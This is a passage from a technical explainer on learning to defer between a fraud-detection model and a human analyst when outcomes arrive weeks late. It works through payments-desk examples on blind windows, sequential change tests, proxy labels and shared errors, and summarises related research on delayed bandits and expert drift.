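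Separate timing curves for each expert may therefore be unreliable until most outcomes are in. It would be safer to assign a random share of payments to each decision-maker, so that both handle the same mix of purchases. This removes differences in how quickly outcomes arrive that are caused by the type of payment, but not those caused by how the desk follows up its cases.

The desk could also compare the model's recorded answers with the analyst's on the payments she reviewed. Provisional labels bias this comparison too, in favour of whoever approves more. Suppose she approved 60 frauds that the model would have declined, and cardholders have reported half of them so far. The model is credited with catching those 30. The other 30 are still labelled legitimate, so they count as false alarms by the model until the reports arrive.

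Reporting speed can also change for everyone at once. If a bank adds a dispute button to its app and reports arrive 30 percent faster, a desk that still uses the old curve at day 30 will estimate a true error rate of 6 percent as 6.9 percent. The analyst will seem less accurate only because cardholders are reporting errors sooner.

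## Changes in expert accuracy while outcomes are pending

The analyst may also really become less accurate, for instance because she is covering for a colleague and has less time for each payment. Her record stays as good as before for the following weeks, because every outcome that arrives in that time belongs to a decision she made before the change.

The blind window runs from a change in the analyst's accuracy until the first outcome of a decision she made after the change arrives. If the delay is fixed, the window lasts exactly as long as the delay. During this time the desk can still see the analyst's answers, her speed, her approval rate and how often she disagrees with the model, but not whether her answers since the change are right.

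### The cost of the blind window

Suppose the payments desk has learned that the analyst is more accurate than the model, so it sends her every payment. On day 200 her error rate jumps from 6 to 14 percent, above the model's 10 percent, and stays there. The desk should switch to the model at once, but outcomes arrive 60 days late. Through day 259, every outcome it receives is for a payment she decided before the change, so her recorded error rate stays at about 6 percent. Because of the delay, she decides 6,000 payments from day 200 through day 259 and makes about 840 errors, 240 more than the model would have made.

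From day 260 the evidence builds up quickly. A standard sequential test keeps a running ratio that compares how well the outcomes fit an error rate of 14 percent with how well they fit 6 percent. Each error multiplies the ratio by 14/6, or 2.33, and each correct decision multiplies it by 86/94, or 0.91. If the ratio falls below 1, the test resets it to 1, and if it reaches 1,000, the test raises an alarm. After the change, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

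0.14 × ln(14/6) + 0.86 × ln(86/94) = 0.042

per outcome. Since ln(1,000) is 6.9, the alarm takes roughly 165 outcomes. These arrive in under two days, during which the desk makes about 7 more extra errors.

The delay therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss, and a better test would hardly help. Lowering the alarm level from 1,000 to 100 would prevent about 2 errors but would raise false alarms from roughly one a year to roughly one a month.

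*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern with classifiers. The experiment generated 100,000 cases with three sudden changes and replaced parts of the model when the drift detector ADWIN signalled a change. Most detections came right after a change when labels were immediate, and about 10,000 cases later when labels were delayed by 10,000 cases. With the delay, the model also spent longer below 50 percent accuracy, the level expected from guessing on this task.

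Random delays can also slow recovery, because outcomes from before and after the change arrive mixed together. *The impact of latency on online classification learning* (2010) reports substantial deterioration and slow recovery when changes coincide with long random delays. Provisional labels can also cause false alarms.

### Reacting after the analyst has recovered

If the bad spell lasts only 60 days, the analyst recovers on day 260, the same day the first outcome from the spell arrives. The test raises its alarm on day 261, and from day 262 the desk sends every payment to the model. Until day 319, all the outcomes arriving for her payments come from the bad spell, so they seem to confirm the decision. But her error rate is back to 6 percent, and the desk makes 4 extra errors a day by avoiding her. It made 240 extra errors during the spell and makes about 240 more afterward, which it would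 have avoided if it had never reacted.

The result depends on how long the spell lasts. If it lasts L days and the delay is d days, never reacting adds 4L errors. Reacting adds 4 × min(L, d) errors before the desk switches to the model, and the same number again before it switches back. The table does not include the roughly two days that the test needs each time.

| Length of the bad spell | Extra errors if the desk never reacts | Extra errors if it follows the late outcomes |
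|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120 | 240 |
| 60 days | 240 | 480 |
| 120 days | 480 | 480 |
| 240 days | 960 | 480 |

Reacting is worthwhile only if the spell lasts more than 120 days, twice the delay. The threshold is lower for a more serious lapse. If her error rate rose to 30 percent, she would make 20 more errors a day than the model, and the threshold would fall to 72 days. On day 261, however, the desk knows only that she was doing badly two months earlier. To decide whether to react, it needs some idea of how long such spells usually last.

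The desk also has to detect her recovery. If it sends her nothing from day 262, it will have only the 200 payments she decided on days 260 and 261 as evidence, but the same test in reverse needs about 210. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect an expert's recovery, and suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

Such checks have to be fairly frequent to be useful. Suppose the desk sends her 5 payments a day while it relies on the model. When she recovers, the first good outcomes take 60 days to arrive, and the desk needs another 42 days to collect 210 of them. It makes about 390 extra errors over those 102 days. With 20 payments a day, the wait falls to about 70 days and the number of extra errors to about 230. But while she is still at 14 percent, 20 checks a day cause 0.8 extra errors a day, compared with 0.2 for 5 checks.

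### When accuracy changes as fast as outcomes arrive

If the analyst's error rate switched between 6 and 14 percent every 60 days, a desk that followed the latest outcomes would nearly always make the wrong choice, using her in her bad periods and the model in her good ones. It would make 4 extra errors a day. A desk that always used the analyst, or always used the model, would be wrong half the time and average 2 extra errors a day.

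Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, make the general argument that a fixed delay adds to regret only once when nothing changes. After a sudden change, the learner has to start again, and the delay adds to regret again. If the best option changes every D rounds and feedback takes D rounds, each piece of feedback is obsolete when it arrives, so learning is impossible.

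Their lower bound covers any algorithm that relies on late outcomes alone. With K options, T rounds, a delay of D rounds and Γ changes, there is always some problem on which its regret is at least of order

min(T, √(K(Γ + 1)T) + (Γ + 1)D).

The last term multiplies the delay by the number of stable periods. With five evenly spaced changes in a year at the desk, Γ + 1 is 6 and D is 6,000, so this term is 36,000, which is close to the total of 36,500 cases. If the analyst's accuracy changed unpredictably every two months, no method based on late outcomes could guarantee that its average loss per case would shrink.

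Knowing when the change happened would not solve the problem. Vernade and colleagues simulated 8,000 rounds with four options and reshuffled the options every 2,000 rounds. One version of the UCB algorithm received the exact time of each change and restarted immediately. At long delays, even this version's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, because it still had to wait to find out which option had become the best. The longest delay was 1,000 rounds, half of each stable period. As a remedy, they propose using early signals that have a stable relation to the final outcome, which a later section covers.

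#### The delay-to-drift ratio

These examples suggest comparing the delay with the time scale of the change. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, define such a ratio as

ρ = Δ / W,

where Δ is the label delay and W is the drift window, the number of cases over which an old pattern gives way to a new one. They call a ratio of 0.25 safe, because the label arrives before the new pattern has replaced the old one. At 1.0 the labels reflect a mixture of both patterns. They call 2.0 unsafe, because the old pattern has gone completely by the time its labels arrive.

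The study tested 15 classifiers on six artificial streams of 100,000 cases, each with one change in the middle. The methods' initial predictions got worse as the ratio grew, although one method improved slightly at first. Predicting the pending cases again with the updated model recovered most of the loss, but later predictions are little help when a payments desk has to approve payments weeks earlier.

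The ratio of delay to drift window explains less than these results suggest. Three of the streams changed gradually over 10,000 cases, and three changed in a single step. Both groups had the same delays, from 2,500 to 20,000 cases, so the ratio was at most 2 in the gradual streams and at least 2,500 in the abrupt ones. Yet Awad and Sengar found no clear difference between the two groups. They also could not calculate the ratio for their six real datasets, whose drift windows are unknown.

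For a human expert, it may be more useful to compare the delay with how long the new accuracy lasts. In the desk's example, reacting reduced errors only when the delay was less than half the length of the bad spell. Like the drift window, that length is unknown until the spell ends, unless similar spells have happened before.

### Changes that repeat

The lower bound from Vernade and colleagues allows the options to change in any way, but real experts may change more predictably. As long as an analyst remains more accurate in the morning than in the afternoon, a deferral rule can learn to switch to the model at noon from two-month-old outcomes as well as from yesterday's.

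Mou and colleagues built two deferral rules that can learn such a pattern. The first has a separate deferral setting for each position in a work session, such as the first image or the thirtieth. The second uses a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases and also receives whether the expert's latest decision was right. If the previous case went to the model, the network reuses the last result it received. Mou and colleagues compared both rules with an ordinary deferral rule that had the same training data but no information about time.

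In their main test, Mou and colleagues had the system sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, in sessions of 50 images. They simulated the experts using the records of three real crowd workers, who had each labelled 200 images. A worker's record determined the probability that the simulated expert was right at each position in the session. Worker 454 was almost perfect for about the first 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Worker 1004 had a brief lapse in the middle and recovered. Worker 54 improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered.

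The table shows how often the whole system, model and expert together, was right.

| Deferral rule | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate setting for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network, immediate feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, feedback every 10 images | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
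| Recurrent network, no feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The recurrent network improved on the ordinary rule by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points with feedback during the session, and by 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points without it. Most of the benefit therefore came from the pattern the network had learned in training.

#### Late, wrong and missing feedback

Mou and colleagues also tested which kind of imperfect feedback does the most harm. For worker 454, immediate feedback added 0.36 points compared with no feedback. The gain fell to 0.15 points when results reached the network only every ten images, but it was still 0.27 when 30 percent of the results were wrong and 0.25 when three-quarters were missing. Their explanation is that occasional wrong or missing results average out, while an old result reflects how the expert performed before changing.

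The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for the ranking is weak. It comes from one worker and five training runs, with large standard errors of 0.21 points for immediate feedback and 0.08 for feedback every ten images. For the other two workers, feedback added less than 0.05 points in every condition.

These delays are also very short. A delay of ten images is a fifth of a session, whereas a chargeback arrives weeks after the analyst's session has ended, too late for the system to use it during that session. The results without feedback are therefore the relevant ones for the payments desk. They are encouraging for changes that follow a daily routine, provided that the desk has enough old outcomes to learn the routine.

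#### Unexpected changes

The day-200 jump at the payments desk is not part of a regular pattern. In the closest test, the simulated expert's accuracy unexpectedly dropped for five images and then returned to its usual curve. With a drop of 15 points, immediate feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers, more than it had added without a drop. Without feedback, the network beat the ordinary rule during the drop by about 1.9 points for worker 454 and 0.4 for worker 1004, but did slightly worse than the rule for worker 54. The learned pattern hurts performance during such a drop because the system keeps deferring at times when the expert is usually good.

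The result was similar when the session ran ten images longer than any in training. If worker 54's accuracy in the extra images was 10 points below its last level, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary rule. The version with a separate setting for each position reused its last setting for the extra images and did better than the ordinary rule in every such test.

#### How far the results apply to real experts

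Only 18 of the 2,571 crowd workers became more than 10 points less accurate between the first and second half of their images, and Mou and colleagues chose their three workers from those 18. Some of the 18 may have stopped paying attention. If a fraud analyst did that, their employer would probably notice in other ways.

A second test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. The shape of the decline came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which compared each preliminary report with the version reviewed by senior staff. The realistic decline was too small to affect the deferral decisions, so Mou and colleagues enlarged it and describe the result as a stress test. AUROC, the chance that the system gives a higher score to an X-ray with a given finding than to one without it, was 0.792 with the ordinary rule and 0.836 with the recurrent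 network. In a third test, on hateful posts, the accuracy curves were invented, and the recurrent network gained between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

The simulated experts also supplied far more data than a person could. In the photograph test, the system trained on 900 sessions, passing through them 200 times and drawing new expert answers each time. That is equivalent to 180,000 sessions with the same expert, or several centuries of work at one session a day. At a real desk, the system would have to learn the analyst's pattern from a few hundred days of work, with only one answer per payment.

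Mou and colleagues replayed the three workers' real answers, and the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This shows that the method still works when some images are harder for the worker than others. However, the accuracy curves came from the same 200 answers per worker, so the test cannot show whether a worker whose accuracy fell after 120 images on one day would do the same on another. A desk relying on old outcomes needs that information.

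### Monitoring without outcomes

When a change is new and the outcomes are weeks away, the desk can use only the signals available immediately. *Change with Delayed Labeling* (Zliobaite, 2010) analyses when a system can detect a change without waiting for labels. Gomes and colleagues summarise the analysis as four cases, which depend on whether the inputs change and whether the true answers for the same inputs change.

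| | True answers for the same inputs change | True answers for the same inputs stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change | Important and observable | Observable, but the best decision for each input stays the same |
| Inputs stay the same | Important but unobservable | No change |

In fraud detection, a change in inputs might be a sudden rise in large payments from new customers. A change in true answers might be that small grocery payments, which used to be safe, are now often fraudulent. If the number and type of grocery payments stay the same, monitoring the inputs alone will not reveal this change. Even when both inputs and answers change, the change in inputs gives information about the change in answers only if the two are related, a condition Krempl and Spiliopoulou state in *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*.

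#### A test on card payments

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested this on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 online payments. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days of data. In each of the next five 30-day periods, a monitoring system compared 52 payment features and the model's scores and uncertainty to their earlier values. Solozobov then altered the data in three ways.

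| Alteration | Payment features | Fraud labels | Periods in which monitoring detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in three features | Changed | Unchanged | 5 of 5 |
| Noise and flipped labels | Changed | Changed | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate | Unchanged | Changed | 0 of 5 |

In the last row, the relabelling reduced the fraud rate in the final period from 3.4 to 0.2 percent, yet every monitoring signal was identical to the one from the unaltered data. The signals could not differ, because the monitoring used only the features and the model's output, and the relabelling changed neither. The result illustrates the unobservable case in the four-way table, but it does not measure how often such changes occur in practice.

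Both perfect scores depend on a comparison with unaltered data, which a real desk would not have. Solozobov counted an alteration as detected if it lowered a combined monitoring score by more than 0.05 compared with the same period without the alteration. The monitoring also reacted to harmless changes. In the first period with noise alone, it signalled a problem although the model was as good at finding fraud as before. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught and the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.179 against 0.178.

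#### What this means for experts

By definition, expert drift can happen without any change in the inputs. Monitoring the payments would then miss it every time, as in the last row of the table. But a desk can also monitor the analyst's answers, which this test did not use. Solozobov describes seven types of signal but tested only three. The untested ones include how often reviewers override the model and how often two models disagree. Solozobov warns that override rates respond only after days or weeks, and that new policies or staff changes can also move them.

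How often the analyst disagrees with the model can signal a change in her accuracy before outcomes arrive. If her errors are independent of the model's, they disagree on 14.8 percent of payments when her error rate is 6 percent and on 21.2 percent when it is 14 percent. The sequential test from the start of this section, applied to disagreements instead of errors, would raise an alarm after about 470 payments. The desk would know that something had changed within five days instead of after 62 days.

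A rise in disagreement alone does not show whether the analyst or the model has changed. The same rise would occur if a new type of fraud pushed the model's error rate from 10 to 17 percent while the analyst's stayed at 6, and switching to the model would then be a serious mistake. Disagreement can also rise because the analyst has improved. Suppose all of the analyst's 6 errors per hundred payments are also among the model's 10, so that the two disagree on 4. If she learns to avoid those errors, they will disagree on 10.

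The approval rate can stay the same even when the expert's accuracy changes. In the earlier example with 20 frauds in every hundred payments, the analyst approved 82. If she later approves 8 frauds instead of 4 and declines 6 good payments instead of 2, her error rate rises from 6 to 14 percent, but she still approves 82.

The hardest changes to detect are in how the expert uses information that the model lacks. Suppose a model has identical data on 100 payments and approves them all, but 20 are fraudulent. A fraud analyst phones the cardholders and declines exactly those 20. If she later stops phoning and declines 20 of 100 such payments at random, she catches 4 of the frauds on average, misses 16 and declines 16 legitimate payments, making 32 errors instead of none. While outcomes are pending, the only visible difference is that she works faster, because her approval rate is still 80 percent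 and she still disagrees with the model on 20 payments.

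## Quick substitutes for the outcome and how they mislead

The payments desk could avoid the 60-day wait by asking a second analyst to review each payment and treating the second verdict as the correct answer. That verdict would be a proxy label, a quick substitute for the outcome. The desk updates a provisional label when a chargeback arrives, but it never corrects a proxy label. If both analysts miss the same fraud, the desk records the miss as a correct decision.

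### Proxy labels in use

| Proxy label | What it measures | How it departs from the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's own verdict | What the expert decided | The expert is right by definition |
| Verdict of a second reader or panel | Whether other experts reach the same answer | Experts with the same training and evidence can make the same mistake |
| A supervisor's reversal | Whether someone checked the decision and disagreed | Mistakes that nobody checked count as correct decisions |
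| Rearrest | Whether police arrested the person again | Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some arrests are mistaken |
| An early complaint | Whether a customer noticed a problem quickly and reported it | Frauds that customers notice late count as good payments, and some complaints concern genuine purchases |

Developers often use expert verdicts as labels when no outcome is on record. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, note that radiology tools are trained to predict radiologists' diagnoses, and hate-speech detectors to predict annotators' ratings. A panel depends less on any one person's judgement, but according to Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2021), in *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts’ Decision Quality*, a panel of physicians usually costs too much to check even a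 small fraction of each doctor's diagnoses.

How often a supervisor reverses an analyst's decisions depends on both how often the analyst errs and how often the supervisor checks. If the supervisor checks a tenth of the analyst's payments and catches every mistake among them, an error rate of 6 percent produces a reversal rate of 0.6 percent. If the supervisor checks an equally accurate colleague twice as often, the colleague will seem twice as error-prone.

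### How shared errors reverse a ranking

If a deferral rule is trained on the analyst's own verdicts, she is always counted as correct. Choosing the model over her would not improve the rule's measured accuracy, so there would be no basis for preferring the model unless training also penalized consulting her.

A second analyst's verdicts do less damage if their errors are unrelated to those of the first analyst and the model. Let a be the accuracy of a decision-maker and p the accuracy of the proxy. When only two answers are possible, two wrong answers must be the same, so the decision-maker agrees with the proxy with probability

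a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p).

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, used this formula to show that the gap between two people's agreement rates equals the gap between their accuracies multiplied by 2p − 1. So the better decision-maker still scores higher if the proxy is right more than half the time. Suppose the analyst is right on 86 percent of payments, as she was after her decline on day 200, and the model on 90 percent. Against a proxy that errs independently on 5 percent of payments, they score 82.4 and 86.0 percent, so both scores are too low but the model still ranks higher.

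Two analysts are unlikely to make mistakes this independently, because they often have the same training, look at the same file and fall for the same tricks. Suppose the second analyst repeats 60 percent of the first one's mistakes and errs on 5 percent of the payments the first one gets right. Their verdicts on 1,000 payments would compare as follows.

| | Second analyst right | Second analyst wrong |
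|---|---|---|
| First analyst right | 817 | 43 |
| First analyst wrong | 56 | 84 |

The model and the first analyst agree on 817 + 84 = 901 payments, so the first analyst scores 90.1 percent. The second analyst is right on 873 payments and wrong on 127. If the model's errors are independent of the second analyst's, the two agree on 0.90 × 873 + 0.10 × 127 = 798 payments, and the second analyst scores 79.8 percent. The first analyst is 4 points less accurate than the second but scores 10 points higher.

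A desk that relied on these scores would send the analyst every payment and make 4 extra errors a day, or 240 over 60 days. A desk that started with the wrong option and waited 60 days for outcomes would make just as many, but it could then correct itself. More proxy labels would only make the first desk more certain of the wrong ranking. The ranking would be wrong even with much less overlap. With the other figures unchanged, the analyst appears better once the proxy repeats more than about 19 percent of her mistakes.

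The same labels obscure her decline. When her error rate was 6 percent, a second analyst with the same habits would have agreed with her on 92.9 percent of payments and with the model on 83.4 percent. After her error rate jumps to 14 percent, agreement with her falls by 2.8 points and agreement with the model falls by 3.5, although the model has not changed. The labels have become less accurate because the second analyst repeats many of her new mistakes.

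When a second analyst's decisions stand in for the outcome, a deferral rule that looks at each case can learn to defer to the first analyst on cases that both analysts get wrong. If both approve every payment in a new scam, the first analyst scores 100 percent on those payments and a model that declines them scores zero, so the rule would learn to send those payments to her.

The bias can also favour the model. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraud analysts see the model's score while they review a payment. If the second analyst relies on that score, the proxy will contain some of the model's errors.

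### A causal account of proxy labels

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use a causal diagram to separate the target that people care about from the label on record. For instance, a hospital may care about medical need but record the cost of care. Arrows show how the target and the label may be related to the recorded features of a case, information only the human has, and the decision itself. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can improve their health and raise the cost of care, so the label would suggest greater need when need had fallen.

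Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of bias. The examples from the payments desk are illustrations.

| Source of bias | Meaning | Example at the payments desk |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the target | The second analyst approves a fraud |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes what happens | A call to the cardholder prevents a fraud |
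| Selective labels | The label exists only after some decisions | A declined payment never leads to a chargeback |
| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on the kind of case | Approved payments are safer than the average payment |
| Confounding | Something unrecorded is related to both decision and outcome | The analyst approved a payment after a reassuring call that nobody recorded |

When the decision affects neither the target nor the label, only measurement error can arise. Guerdan and colleagues place human annotations in this category. A second analyst can judge a declined payment as easily as an approved one, so the desk gets labels for declined payments, which chargebacks can't provide, but those labels include the second analyst's mistakes.

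If decisions don't affect outcomes, the private information the expert learns on the phone is a reason to defer to her. But if they do, her decisions also determine which payments produce labels, and a model trained on approved payments cannot fully correct for information it doesn't have.

According to Guerdan and colleagues, developers build a system by first choosing a label to represent the target and then training a model to predict that label. The usual test on held-out data checks only the second step. According to their survey of methods, the deferral method of Madras and colleagues and four related methods treat the label and the target as identical and correct for none of the five biases. Of 72 experiments with people on AI-assisted decisions, 66 made the same assumption, and also assumed that the human and the model had the same information and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

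Guerdan and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how wrong the labels can be before a conclusion changes. The 19 percent threshold for repeated mistakes is a simple example. They also recommend outcome cross-validation, in which developers train a system on one proxy and test it on others. The desk could check whether the analyst still beats the model when it judges them by early complaints. This helps only if the proxies have different weaknesses, because an investigator who misses the same scams as both analysts would confirm the wrong ranking.

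### Expert consistency as evidence of correctness

Some researchers treat agreement among experts as evidence that they are right. Agreement is hard to measure when only one expert has decided each case, so De-Arteaga and colleagues infer it from past decisions. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95 percent.

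A confident prediction may reflect the habits of one expert who handles all cases of that kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions carried slightly more weight. They keep a case if no expert has much influence on the prediction, or if the influence is spread over many experts who mostly push it in the same direction. They use the experts' decisions as training labels for these cases and the recorded outcomes for the rest. In a deferral version, the system hands the consistent cases to the expert and trains the model on the others.

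De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that the combined labels are at least as accurate as the recorded ones if, on the consistent cases, the experts are right at least as often as the recorded labels. Past decisions alone cannot show whether this condition holds, so someone has to judge it from knowledge of the field.

They tested the idea with 20 simulated experts who decided which emergency patients needed priority. The recorded label was hospitalisation, but patients over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority, and the experts knew this. The table gives each model's AUROC for identifying patients who need priority. The hybrid in the last column imitates the experts on cases they judge consistently and, for the rest, uses a model trained on recorded outcomes.

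| Experts' mistakes | Recorded outcomes only | Experts' decisions only | Combined labels | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random decisions on younger patients without pain who need hospital care | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 | 0.794 |
| Half the experts deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.790 |
| Every expert denies priority to 80% of women who need it | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 | 0.790 |
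| Every expert denies priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 | 0.539 |

The method worked when only some experts were biased, or when bias affected only some of their decisions, but it reproduced a bias that all of them always applied. Comparing selection rates gave some warning. When the method failed, combined labels shifted the gap between women's and men's selection rates by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the biased scenarios where it worked.

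The hybrid never did meaningfully better than a model trained on recorded outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect the deferral version to perform almost the same as the hybrid, so the simulation is stronger evidence for using consistency in training than for deferring the consistent cases.

They also studied 46,544 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The label was whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days. But call workers try to judge whether a child is at risk, and many children at risk need other kinds of help. Combined labels made the model better at prioritising cases where a social worker confirmed the allegation or the family was offered services, and it still predicted removals well. The method of Madras and colleagues did about as well on removals but significantly worse on the other two measures. Those measures are also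 proxies for the child's risk, because they are official judgements and are available only for calls that workers chose to investigate.

### Ranking experts without outcomes

Researchers can also use agreement to rank the experts themselves. Kurvers and colleagues calculated how often each person agreed with everyone else who judged the same cases, and compared this with the person's accuracy. The rank correlation is 1 if ranking people by agreement and by accuracy gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

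| Experts | Cases | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 images of skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical events | 0.84 |

Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019) likewise proved that a worker's average closeness to other workers is a good estimate of competence under a wide range of statistical models. Neither result shows that agreement is a reliable measure of accuracy in every comparison. Kurvers and colleagues found that people who agreed more with others were not more accurate on cases that most people got wrong. They also warn that the method can fail when errors are more strongly correlated in some subgroups than in others. Human analysts and a model may be such subgroups, and these datasets contained only people.

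At most workplaces, experts have no cases in common. Geva and Saar-Tsechansky (2021), in *Who Is a Better Decision Maker?*, developed a method that ranks them from their past decisions alone. As Dong and colleagues describe it, the method trains a separate model on each expert's decisions. To score one expert, the other experts' models vote on each of that expert's cases. The score is

C_agree / (C_agree + C_disagree),

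where C_agree is the total confidence of the votes that match the expert's decisions and C_disagree the total for those that don't. The score puts experts in order but does not estimate how often they are right.

Dong and colleagues use a few true answers to convert each expert's score into an estimated accuracy. They pool the cases with known answers and create synthetic experts by reversing a chosen share of those answers, so an expert with 10 percent reversed is 90 percent accurate. They fit a straight line to the synthetic experts' scores and accuracies, then use it to estimate each real expert's accuracy. They also calculate the share of each real expert's decisions that match the known answers, and use whichever estimate seems more reliable or a mixture of both.

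The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracies, in percentage points. The tax auditors were 20 simulated experts with accuracies from 61 to 80 percent. The review readers were 40 real crowd workers who each judged whether 200 product reviews were positive.

| True answers per expert | Tax auditors: new method | Tax auditors: plain share correct | Review readers: new method | Review readers: plain share correct |
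|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 14.2 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The method helps most when true answers are scarce, as they are for a new analyst. The journal version, *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts’ Decision Quality* (2025), also reports an advantage over existing methods across tasks and levels of expertise. But an average error of 4 to 6 points is at least as large as the gap between the analyst and the model at the payments desk. With five answers per crowd worker, simply comparing decisions with a model trained on the pooled true answers did almost as well, with an error of 6.2 points.

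Dong and colleagues also tested shared errors by making all the simulated experts 20 percentage points more likely to err on the same tenth or so of cases. Their method still matched or beat the alternatives. The experts were still 41 to 60 percent accurate on those cases, so this test was milder than one in which a scam fools everyone. The method also assumes that all experts see the same mix of cases, and a deferral rule breaks this assumption when it sends different kinds of cases to different experts.

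An expert with private information can get an undeservedly low score. The analyst who phoned cardholders correctly declined 20 of 100 payments with identical data, but the other experts' models might vote to approve all 100. Her score would then be 80 percent, the same as if she had declined 20 at random. Geva and Saar-Tsechansky acknowledge that such missing information makes ranking harder.

### When a proxy is better than waiting

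A fallible proxy can still reduce errors if it arrives early. Suppose a second analyst gives verdicts on the same day, is right 90 percent of the time and errs independently of both decision-makers. With the original error rates of 6 and 10 percent, the first analyst would agree with these verdicts 85.2 percent of the time and the model 82.0 percent. Because this gap is smaller, the desk needs about 1,070 labels for each decision-maker instead of 370. If it alternates between them, it has those labels after about 21 days and makes 43 extra errors, compared with 136 by day 68 if it waits for outcomes. The second analyst has to do more than 2,100 additional reviews.

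Even the second analyst who repeats 60 percent of the first one's mistakes could help detect a change. If that analyst reviewed every payment, the sequential test from the previous section would raise an alarm about 1,300 payments, or 13 days, after the jump to 14 percent, compared with about 62 days using outcomes. The alarm would justify a closer look at the first analyst's work, but the second analyst's labels would be a bad basis for choosing between the first analyst and the model.

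A proxy may also be less noisy than the outcome. *WOMAC* (2025), a proposal for scoring forecasters, gives the example of an event with a 5 percent chance that happens anyway. An expert who forecast 6 percent gets a poor score against the outcome, but a good one against a peer estimate of 4 percent. In practice, the peer estimate can be the average forecast of the experts with the best records, so the organisers still need outcomes to select those experts.

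Waiting never reveals how a declined payment would have turned out. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* examines a general version of this problem, in which an adviser recommends one option, a decision-maker may choose another, and an observer sees only the result of the chosen one. The paper considers whether the observer can eventually tell if the adviser or the decision-maker is better informed.

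A review panel could give the desk some evidence about its declined payments. In the earlier example where the model declined more good payments than the analyst, counting only chargebacks gave the analyst 4 errors per hundred payments and the model 3. Suppose a panel reviews the declined payments and is right on 80 percent of them, whether the analyst or the model declined them. Adding the declines it judges mistaken to the chargebacks gives the analyst 8.8 recorded errors per hundred payments and the model 12.0. The true figures are 6 and 10, so both counts are too high, but they correctly rank the analyst ahead of the model.

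## Combining quick signals with late outcomes

A colleague's quick verdict does less harm if the desk uses it only to predict the outcome and still collects the outcome later. The verdict is then an intermediate signal instead of a proxy label. The desk can use old cases to estimate how often each signal accompanies a mistake, and new cases to estimate how often the signal occurs now.

Suppose a colleague looks at the analyst's decisions on the same day and flags those that seem wrong. Past outcomes show that 82 percent of flagged decisions were errors, compared with 2 percent of the rest. If the colleague now flags a share f of her decisions, her estimated error rate is

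0.82 × f + 0.02 × (1 − f).

With 5 percent flagged, the estimate is 6 percent. If the share rises to 15 percent on day 200, the estimate rises to 14 percent, well above the model's 10 percent. The sequential test used earlier for late outcomes needs about 100 payments to detect this rise in flags, so the desk can switch to the model after a day or two, with fewer than 10 extra errors instead of about 250. If the desk keeps sending her 20 payments a day, it can also detect her recovery from the flags in about a week, compared with 70 days from outcomes.

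The estimate fails if her new mistakes raise no flags. The colleague still flags 5 percent of her decisions, so the estimate stays at 6 percent while her actual error rate is 14 percent. Among the unflagged decisions, the error rate has risen from 2 to more than 10 percent, but the desk learns this only from day 260, when the outcomes start to arrive. By then it has lost as much as a desk without any signal, although it can at least correct the link it assumed between flags and errors.

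A false alarm is also possible. If the colleague becomes stricter and flags 15 percent of equally good work, the desk will abandon the better decision-maker and make 4 extra errors a day until the outcomes show that the link has changed.

In fraud detection, criminals have a reason to change the link between quick signals and late outcomes. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes the drift in fraud as adversarial, and notes that fraudsters sometimes retry old methods to see whether the system still catches them. If a scam looks ordinary to one analyst, a colleague who reviews the case may miss it too.

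### NSD-UCRL2

Vernade and colleagues used the idea in a bandit algorithm called NSD-UCRL2. Their example is a book recommendation service, where data on whether a customer downloads a book is available immediately, but data on whether the customer reads it arrives much later. A book's popularity can change suddenly, while the chance that a customer who downloads it will read it stays fixed.

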